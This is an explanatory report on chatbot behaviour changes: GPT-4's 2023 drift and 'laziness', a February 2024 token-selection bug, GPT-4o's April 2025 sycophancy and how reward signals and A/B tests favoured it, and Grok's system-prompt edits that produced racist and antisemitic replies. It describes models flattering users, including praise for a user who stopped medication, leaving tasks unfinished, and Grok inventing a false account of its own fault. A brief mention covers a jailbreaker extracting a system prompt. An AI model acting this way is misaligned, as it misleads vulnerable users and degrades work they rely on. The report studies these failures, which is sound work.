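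GPT-4's behaviour did change between March and June 2023, in some cases drastically, but nobody showed that the model had lost capability. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not accusing OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose, a popular theory at the time because a weaker model would be cheaper to run. In slides from that October, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. They had conceded in July that this was little comfort to a frustrated user.

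The broader complaint about ChatGPT remains unresolved. The study used the API, and The Decoder noted that many users had reported differences between GPT-4 in the API and in ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted how it worked. OpenAI softened its tone after the study appeared. According to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*, Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with outside developers for the company, thanked users for their reports and suggested a public set of tests for comparing new models. DailyAI relayed a note in which OpenAI said that most of its measures had improved but that some tasks might have got worse. OpenAI did not link specific complaints to specific changes in the note.

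### "Lazy" GPT-4 in late 2023

The complaints that began in November 2023 were more specific. Users said that ChatGPT no longer finished tasks. Sherry's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* describes a Reddit user who asked for a spreadsheet of 15 entries and got one entry, with a suggestion to fill in the rest. Others said that ChatGPT had written complete code files only weeks earlier but now wrote a snippet and left the rest to them.

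This time, OpenAI had just made a change that could plausibly explain the complaints. It had introduced GPT-4 Turbo, whose first API version, gpt-4-1106-preview, was named for November 6. On December 7, the company wrote on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 getting lazier and had not updated the model since November 11. That timing is consistent with reports from users who noticed a difference in the second half of November. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some of them saw refusals after Thanksgiving, November 23. The timing does not explain why some people had already called GPT-4 lazy in July.

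OpenAI said the laziness was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. It added that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice such patterns. Zou told CIO Dive that the reports resembled the unintended changes his study had found.

Tests by aider, an open-source coding assistant, show how a company could miss the problem. Its usual benchmark had 133 short programming exercises, and GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only the two or three with the most code. Failing all of those would lower its score by about 2 percentage points. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* therefore introduced a second benchmark of 89 tasks, each of which required moving a long function to another place in a large file. A program checked that the moved function was about as long as the original, so a model couldn't pass by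 writing a comment such as "include original method body" in place of the code.

The November model passed 20 per cent of these tasks and the June version of GPT-4 passed 26 per cent. The gap is only about five tasks, so it could easily be chance. However, 28 per cent of the files were too large for the June version to read, and it passed about 36 per cent of the remaining tasks. This suggests that the new model was lazier, although the files that the June version could not read were probably also the hardest. Models could also fail for reasons other than laziness. The November model failed 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12, and edits that the software could not apply would also have counted as failures.

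The same post shows that the November model's score rose from 20 to 61 per cent, with no change to its weights, when it was asked for edits in the format that programmers' tools use to list changed lines. Two developers using the same model through different tools could therefore honestly disagree about how lazy it was. Users also traded tricks such as telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers or would tip it. Theia Vogel, a software developer, found that offering a $200 tip made replies 13 per cent longer, though not necessarily more complete. When aider's developer combined a $2,000 tip with other emotional appeals, scores fell.

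On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, which it described in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", according to Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024).

Independent tests were less favourable. aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the January model did better than November's with the older edit format but worse with the newer one, and judged it lazier overall. The next version, in April, scored 34 per cent on the same test, and aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. That comparison must be with scores in the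 newer format, since November's model scored only 20 per cent in the older one. On the general benchmark of 133 exercises, the April model scored 62 per cent, barely below the 63 to 66 per cent of earlier GPT-4 models, so a company that looked only at that benchmark would have seen almost nothing wrong.

OpenAI's statements confirm the behaviour that users reported. They do not establish how much lazier the November model was than its predecessor, or what in its training or serving caused the change.

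### The winter-break theory

OpenAI had not explained the change, so users proposed their own explanations. The best known was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December and was imitating them. This was possible in principle because a chatbot's system prompt can include the current date, which could affect its replies.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the court-records company UniCourt, used the API to test whether GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter replies when told it was December. He gave the model the same programming task with two system prompts, one setting the date in May and the other in December. In a post that Willison (2023) quoted on December 11, he reported 477 replies for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave p < 2.28 × 10^−7.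 If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 4 million such experiments.

The difference is only about 5 per cent, despite the tiny p-value. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths of individual replies had a standard deviation of roughly 630, three times the gap between the months. If the lengths followed a bell curve, someone comparing one reply from each month would find the December reply longer about 40 per cent of the time. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, likewise said the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

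Arawjo also tried to reproduce the result and could not. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports his objection that the t-test was a poor choice because the lengths of ChatGPT's replies do not follow a bell curve. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a t-test with 477 replies in each group is still reliable with a fair amount of skew. The failure to reproduce the result matters more. CIO Dive mentions other users who also had trouble reproducing it, but Vogel repeated the experiment and did get longer replies on average for May. A small replication could easily miss an effect of this size, because an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 140 replies in each group.

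The date may have had a slight influence, but it is a poor explanation for the complaints. They began in November, and a 5 per cent reduction in length would not account for a reply that left out 14 of the 15 rows in a spreadsheet.

### The nonsense replies of February 20, 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users replies that made no sense. ForkLog's *Users Report Nonsensical Responses from ChatGPT* describes replies that mixed English, Spanish, Latin and random letters, and others that kept repeating one phrase. Users posted screenshots, and OpenAI announced at 6:40 p.m. Eastern that it was investigating, according to Gizmodo.

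The company's status page lists times that match Universal Time, five hours ahead. It shows that OpenAI announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m. and identified the problem seven minutes later, so engineers had presumably started looking before the public notice. OpenAI declared ChatGPT back to normal at 7:14 the next morning, about seven and a half hours after the notice, and published an explanation the day after that.

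OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the problem to an "optimization to the user experience". A language model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens, and the system chose slightly wrong numbers, which produced senseless sequences of words. In more technical terms, the company wrote that its inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

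OpenAI did not publish the faulty calculation, but even small errors at this step do a lot of damage. The numbers are only labels, so the token next to the right one on the list may be unrelated to it. The model also uses its earlier tokens to produce later ones, so even correct calculations after an error start from nonsense.

A fault limited to certain GPU configurations would affect only the users whose requests reached those machines. An offline evaluation could also miss it by running the same weights on other hardware. OpenAI did not say in its account what testing the optimization had gone through. Token-selection faults in Anthropic's Claude in 2025 took far longer to find, because most of the affected replies still looked like ordinary text. In February 2024 users could recognize the fault without a benchmark or an earlier version for comparison, since habituation could not explain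 replies that were a jumble of Spanish and Latin.

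## April 2025: flattery in GPT-4o

Flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than the gibberish of February 2024, because praise for an idea looks normal to the person who had it and may be deserved. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days users complained that it praised them whatever they told it. OpenAI soon agreed with them and withdrew the update. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much longer account on May 2.

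Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, a term that covers both flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong or about to do something unwise. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. The behaviour users complained about therefore also broke OpenAI's own rules.

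### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. That Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and OpenAI said that by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday, April 28, they began returning all users to the previous version, which they did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

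OpenAI did not say what evidence had convinced it by Sunday. Tangermann reports in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* that Adler thought the company had not known the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter. That seems likely, because the new version had looked better on OpenAI's usual measures before the launch, and there is no obvious reason why its results would have worsened over a weekend.

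Many of the complaints concerned tone. Users reported extravagant compliments on how smart and wonderful they were, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), and Altman conceded on X that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery). Other reports were more alarming. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions that ChatGPT reassured people who said they had harmed animals.

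Users staged some of the best-known examples. One mocked the chatbot by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations praising hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* A plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT also praised, was presumably a joke too. Readers could not tell whether the user with the radio signals was ill or testing the model.

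Staging weakened these reports less than provocation had weakened those about Bing Chat. A chatbot receives only text, so its answer to someone pretending to have an eating disorder is good evidence of what it would tell someone who had one and used the same words. But a staged prompt cannot show by itself that the model changed, because the GPT-4o of a month earlier might have given the same answer. The timing of the reports was better evidence of a change. People who used ChatGPT for quite different things noticed the same fault within a few days of one another, and habituation, OpenAI's explanation for the complaints of 2023, would not have affected them all at once.

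### Did the change begin in March?

Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y ...". OpenAI's two posts cover only the update of April 24 and 25, so if Altman was right, the shift began earlier than the posts imply.

The most detailed reporting on the episode, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's (2025) *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, supports him. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the April update HH and the previous version, released in late March, GG. The rollback restored GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. They write that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

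In March, Altman and his colleagues had also received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that these messages alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. The emails are weak evidence about GG in particular, since some may have arrived before its release.

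OpenAI has not published a comparison of GG with its predecessors, so the size of the March change is unknown. People who complained of flattery in early April were probably right, but OpenAI's only confirmation is one sentence from Altman.

The rollback therefore removed the latest increase in flattery but left any increase from March in place, except for what new instructions could reduce. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production, and that system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's replies than further training.

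### How a reward signal can favour flattery

OpenAI gave the April update the same kind of post-training as its earlier ones. The reward signals in the reinforcement learning stage rate such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published the formula that combines the signals, but the simplest would be a weighted sum:

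R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is a reply's score on one signal and each w is the weight of that signal.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can vote before they have acted on a reply's advice and found out whether it was any good, which gives agreeable answers an advantage. In its first post, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Fortune (2026), covering a *Science* study of flattering advice, likewise noted that people may appreciate, at least in the moment, a chatbot that makes them feel better about a wrong choice.

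OpenAI had been collecting the votes for a couple of years, and Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time it had trained on them in this way. But users' tastes had probably shaped GPT-4o before. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model.

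Besides the votes, the update included changes involving memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not specify what that signal measured.

An invented example shows how two changes that are acceptable separately can be bad together. A user plans to leave a steady job for a hopeless business, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The primary signal, which has a weight of 1, scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. Two new signals each have a weight of 0.5. One is based on users' votes and scores the replies 0.3 and 0.7. The other measures how well a reply suits the user's known tastes and scores them 0.4 and 0.8.

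| Signals in use | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Primary and votes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Primary and tastes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 27% |
| All three | 1.15 | 1.25 | 73% |

The last column assumes that before this training the model gives each reply half the time. It uses a textbook formula in which training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

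exp((difference in reward) / β)

where β, here 0.1, controls how far training may pull the model from its starting point. OpenAI may well use a different method, but the lesson doesn't depend on the details. Nobody in this example touched the primary signal. Its share of the total weight fell from all to half, and the preferred reply flipped. With either new signal alone the candid reply still earns more, so a developer who tried the changes one at a time might approve both, even though each has already made flattery more than five times as common.

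OpenAI was less certain about the role of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A link is plausible because remembered chats give the model more information about what a user believes and hopes to hear. If so, a tester with a fresh account would have seen less flattery than someone who had confided in ChatGPT for months.

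No published experiment separates the effects of these factors. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the votes, then without the memory changes, and so on, and measure how often each version flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause than OpenAI's posts, reporting that staff traced the problem to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

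The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI did not name that message as a cause in either of its posts. Outsiders had only a purported copy of the prompt. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing it.

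### Why the review did not stop the update

GPT-4o's flattery should have been easy to find. Microsoft had to limit the number of turns in Bing Chat because of problems in long conversations, which its staff rarely tested, but GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary chats. Asking it for an opinion on bad ideas a few hundred times would probably have exposed the problem if anyone had scored the replies for flattery.

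OpenAI acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related matters such as emotional reliance. Its offline evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and here the user meant no harm. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but its evaluations would miss serving faults in Claude later in 2025.

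OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. The company compares versions in these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was nearly circular, because it measured whether people liked the model's replies just after training had rewarded the model for replies that attract a thumbs-up.

More testers would not have helped. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up votes from 80 to 82 per cent. With 1,000 votes for each version, that gap could easily be chance. With 100,000 votes each, it would be about eleven times the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, and would look like overwhelming proof that the flattering version is better.

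According to the *Times* investigation, engineers made many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, return rate had become an important metric under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. If flattery makes people return, choosing the candidate with the best return rate favors flattery again, after training has already rewarded it.

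The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. Some said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake in the affair was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

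Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. They also report, citing three employees, that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy before the decision to launch.

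The two accounts conflict unless the discussion on Slack was separate from the formal test results. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and the employees are unnamed, so an outsider cannot settle the matter.

The testers may also have found it hard to separate tone from substance. Cinoo Lee, a co-author of the study in *Science*, told reporters that the researchers had varied the tone of the advice while keeping its content the same, and that tone had made no difference to the results. A model can endorse a terrible plan in a dry tone or criticize it honestly in a warm one, so a reviewer who reports only that a model gushes leaves out the more dangerous problem, which is its approval of bad plans.

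OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so their unease about HH may have been weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. If they had doubts about every second release, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence of a problem. Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the backlash reflected far more than a flaw in training methods. The decision to launch supports his view, because by that stage managers had to weigh good metrics against the testers' unease and had no test that could have quantified it.

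The A/B test and the public complaints may both have been accurate. A vote records whether one person liked one reply, but people who compared notes on Reddit could see ChatGPT giving the same praise to many strangers, which made each compliment worthless. The complaints were correct about how the model behaved, even though most users may still have liked HH that weekend.

### Flattery after the rollback

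HH was in general use for only about four days, so outsiders had little time to test it. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a test of whether models validate irrational beliefs and mirror conspiratorial thinking, but it appeared on April 30, after OpenAI had finished the rollback. In July, Georgetown Law still listed the April update's performance on OpenAI's own measures as an open question.

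To test the restored version, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said there was no evidence that any human was literally a god. Tangermann describes a Reddit user who proposed a business finding jars to fit people's spare lids and told ChatGPT they had emailed their boss to quit. ChatGPT urged the user to ask for the job back.

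Tangermann's own prompts, written for *Futurism*, had mixed results. When he proposed a scheme for people to mail in the coins from their piggy banks, ChatGPT warned that the postage would cost more than the coins were worth. But it called a service that peels other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!" and congratulated him on going all in when he said he had quit his job to pursue it. These replies show that the restored version could still flatter people, but they are too few to show how often it did.

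Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, was more systematic. Writing online as sjadler (2025), he asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have revealed if the company had run them. Tangermann quotes his conclusion that the problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have over-corrected.

Over-correction is possible because stubbornness can pass for honesty in a test. If a tester presents a chatbot with 100 bad ideas and counts how many it endorses, a chatbot that rejects every idea, good or bad, gets a perfect score. To catch this, the tester must also include good ideas, or correct the chatbot when it makes a mistake and see whether it accepts the correction.

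*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how readily real models deferred to users and how readily they revised their answers in light of other information. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90 (out of a maximum of 1) among open-weight models. The comparison covered default models and models with simple remedies, including system prompts that warned against sycophancy. OpenAI's first remedy, on the night of April 27, was also a change to the system prompt, so it may have made ChatGPT somewhat less willing to accept a valid correction, though nobody has published a test of that.

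Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested GPT-4o on requests for personal advice, which have no factual answer to check the reply against. They used open-ended questions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They gave the same material to models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and VentureBeat reported that all the models were sycophantic. Flattery was therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but the April update had made it strong enough in GPT-4o for casual users to notice.

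The harm did not stop with the rollback either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Cases that journalists collect cannot establish how much any one version contributed, because people also have such crises without a chatbot, and hundreds of millions were using ChatGPT. But if GG was sycophantic too, no one could have expected a rollback to it to end these crises.

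### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, and there is good public evidence that it did. The GPT-5 System Card, published in August 2025, describes such tests. OpenAI scored replies in conversations that resembled real use, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its thinking model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

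OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, and a model trained to lower a score should do well on it. The measurements on real traffic are more convincing, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 69 per cent drop could mean a fall from 10 per cent of replies to about 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

An outside audit found a smaller improvement than those percentages might suggest. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in ChatGPT's own chat interface, as ordinary users would encounter them. GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter users than to push back. The researchers also repeated part of an August benchmark through the API. By early October, GPT-4o was behaving much as before, but GPT-5's results had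 completely reversed, so its August results were a poor guide to its behaviour just two months later.

OpenAI kept extending its tests. For an update to GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, it created new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. In 2026 it added Deployment Simulation, its method of counting faults before release.

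It also delivered the promised choice of personalities. By November 2025 users could pick styles such as candid, quirky and friendly. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that by January 2026 they could also adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its release notes now cover small changes but don't always specify what the company altered.

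Promises about decisions are harder to check. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Only a record of blocked launches would show that it had kept these promises. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

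OpenAI continued to train on what users like. It promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction, but it continuously trained GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request, on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Although the router doesn't write replies, it can still learn to send people to the model that pleases them.

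The commercial pressure behind the April decision persisted. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

Many users had disliked GPT-5, which they found colder than GPT-4o. That complaint fits OpenAI's measurements, since the company had deliberately trained the new model to flatter people less. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying customers within a day. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, officially because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it. Officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by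 The Decoder. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

Eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users were still campaigning for its return. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The campaigners were most immediately concerned about OpenAI's plan to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o from the API on October 23. That version dates from May 2024, almost a year before the update that users had called a sycophant.

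## May and July 2025: changes to Grok's instructions

OpenAI had trained the flattery into GPT-4o, but a provider can also change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without training, by editing its system prompt. Changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up a racist conspiracy theory under unrelated posts in May 2025 and to publish antisemitic abuse in July. Users noticed within hours both times, and xAI confirmed within days that the instructions had changed.

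Most chatbot conversations are private, but Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can get a public reply by tagging it in a post. Outsiders could therefore check complaints about Grok much more easily than complaints about Bing Chat or ChatGPT.

### Replies about South Africa on May 14

On Wednesday, May 14, users who asked Grok about unrelated topics got passages about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast getting one after asking for a player's statistics. Another user got one after asking how many times HBO had changed its name, according to Passionfruit (2025). Dupré writes in *Elon Musk’s Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About “White Genocide”* that *New York Times* journalist Aric Toler drew attention to the replies and that Gizmodo was the first to report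 on them.

For Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, the reporter searched X for "puppy", found a comedy writer's 2024 photo of his dog, and asked Grok under it whether the post was true. Grok replied with a paragraph about farm murders in South Africa. The fault did not affect every reply, since Grok answered sensibly when asked the same question under a well-known joke about a household budget, and when asked about a *Time* article.

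Three tries are strong evidence here, though they would prove little about most faults. If Grok normally raises South Africa in reply to 1 in 10,000 unrelated posts, the chance of seeing this at least once in three tries is about 0.03 per cent. If a third of all replies are affected, the chance is about 70 per cent (1 − (2/3)^3), more than 2,000 times higher.

South Africa was in the news that week. The first white South Africans the Trump administration had accepted as refugees had landed in the United States on Monday, and Musk had been posting about the subject. More people than usual were presumably asking Grok about it. That could explain a rise in replies about South Africa under posts on that topic, but not under unrelated posts, such as a photo of a dog.

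The main change was how often Grok raised the subject, and its position may have barely changed. The reply under the dog photo called the claim highly contested and noted that official data and courts challenged it. Gizmodo also found a user who had asked Grok about the claim in March and asked again that day whether anything had changed. Grok's answer was still that there was no credible evidence for it.

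### The unauthorized edit

xAI posted its explanation on the evening of May 15 in California, which was already May 16 in Universal Time, so news reports give both dates. In the statement, which VentureBeat quotes at length, the company said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

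The end of the episode is harder to date. 404 Media wrote that the replies went on for a few hours on Wednesday. At 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, roughly twelve hours after the edit, Gizmodo noted that Grok's reply about the dog and many others had disappeared. The fault was gone by Thursday, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025).

A prompt edit fits this pattern well because the same instructions go in front of every request, so one edit can affect users everywhere at once, and reversing it ends the behaviour just as quickly. Grok's replies had also cited its instructions before xAI did. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply to a question about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok wrote that it had been "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

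Such a reply is some evidence, because the system prompt is part of the model's input and the model can repeat it, as Bing Chat did with its rules. A model has no comparable record of its training. When Mediaite later asked what had happened, Grok replied that the cause was a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. Grok probably made up this answer, which contradicts xAI's statement.

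xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. The company also promised constant monitoring and new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Neowin (2025) reports that whoever made the edit had got round the existing review process. If so, tests before release could not have caught the fault, because the edit never went through them.

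xAI had also blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder also describes a reply from the days after the May edit in which Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and notes that xAI had not clarified whether the edit caused it. One reply on a subject the user had raised is not enough to show whether it did.

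### Antisemitic replies on July 8

On July 4, Musk said that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference. xAI then edited the published prompt over the holiday weekend, according to PolitiFact. JNS dates the edit to Sunday, July 6, but Fortune (2025) dates it to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI. The new lines included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

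On Tuesday, July 8, a post showing Grok generalizing about Jewish people began to go viral, the Daily Dot (2025) reports. In other replies, Grok praised Hitler or described sexual violence against a particular user. Many replies used the same phrase, which antisemites attach to Jewish surnames. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said it had briefly tested the new version and found it repeating extremists' terminology, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). xAI deleted several of the posts the same day, CBS News reported.

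xAI apologized on Saturday, July 12. It attributed the replies to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the language model and had been active for 16 hours, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the start as about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, so the update would have ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. This agrees with the outside evidence. Gizmodo (2025) reproduces a post from 12:25 p.m. on July 8 in which a user urged Grok to continue, and Engadget reports that xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

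Some of the behaviour predated the code that xAI activated on July 7. Axios found a July 5 reply in which Grok repeated an antisemitic claim about Hollywood. It also cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used the stock phrase before, although he thought the recent prompt changes had made matters far worse. Users who said that Grok had suddenly become much worse were right, but the 16 hours probably cover a surge in the behaviour rather than its first appearance.

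### Three old instructions

xAI said the update had brought back instructions it no longer used. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines the company blamed. One instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third instructed it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had found these lines through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which matter. Its statement gives no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with each line in place or removed.

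The instruction to reflect a post's tone was especially risky on X. In a sample of 169,137 prompts and replies, *Asking Grok* (2026) found that users had posted 79.8 per cent of the prompts as replies in existing threads. Grok therefore usually had somebody else's post to imitate. In a thread full of extremist remarks, the instruction made an extremist reply more likely, and that reply became part of the thread for the next user who tagged Grok.

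Gizmodo describes far-right users who saw what Grok would write and asked it for more, and Musk complained on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without such prompting, so provocation, as with Bing Chat, affected how often the behaviour occurred but could not account for all of it.

Grok also imitated its users in milder ways at other times. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million public posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. They used a program to detect toxic language in Grok's replies and then read the 366 it flagged. Toxic replies tended to appear when users asked Grok to play a character or when it copied their profanity. The old instructions may therefore have strengthened a habit the model already had.

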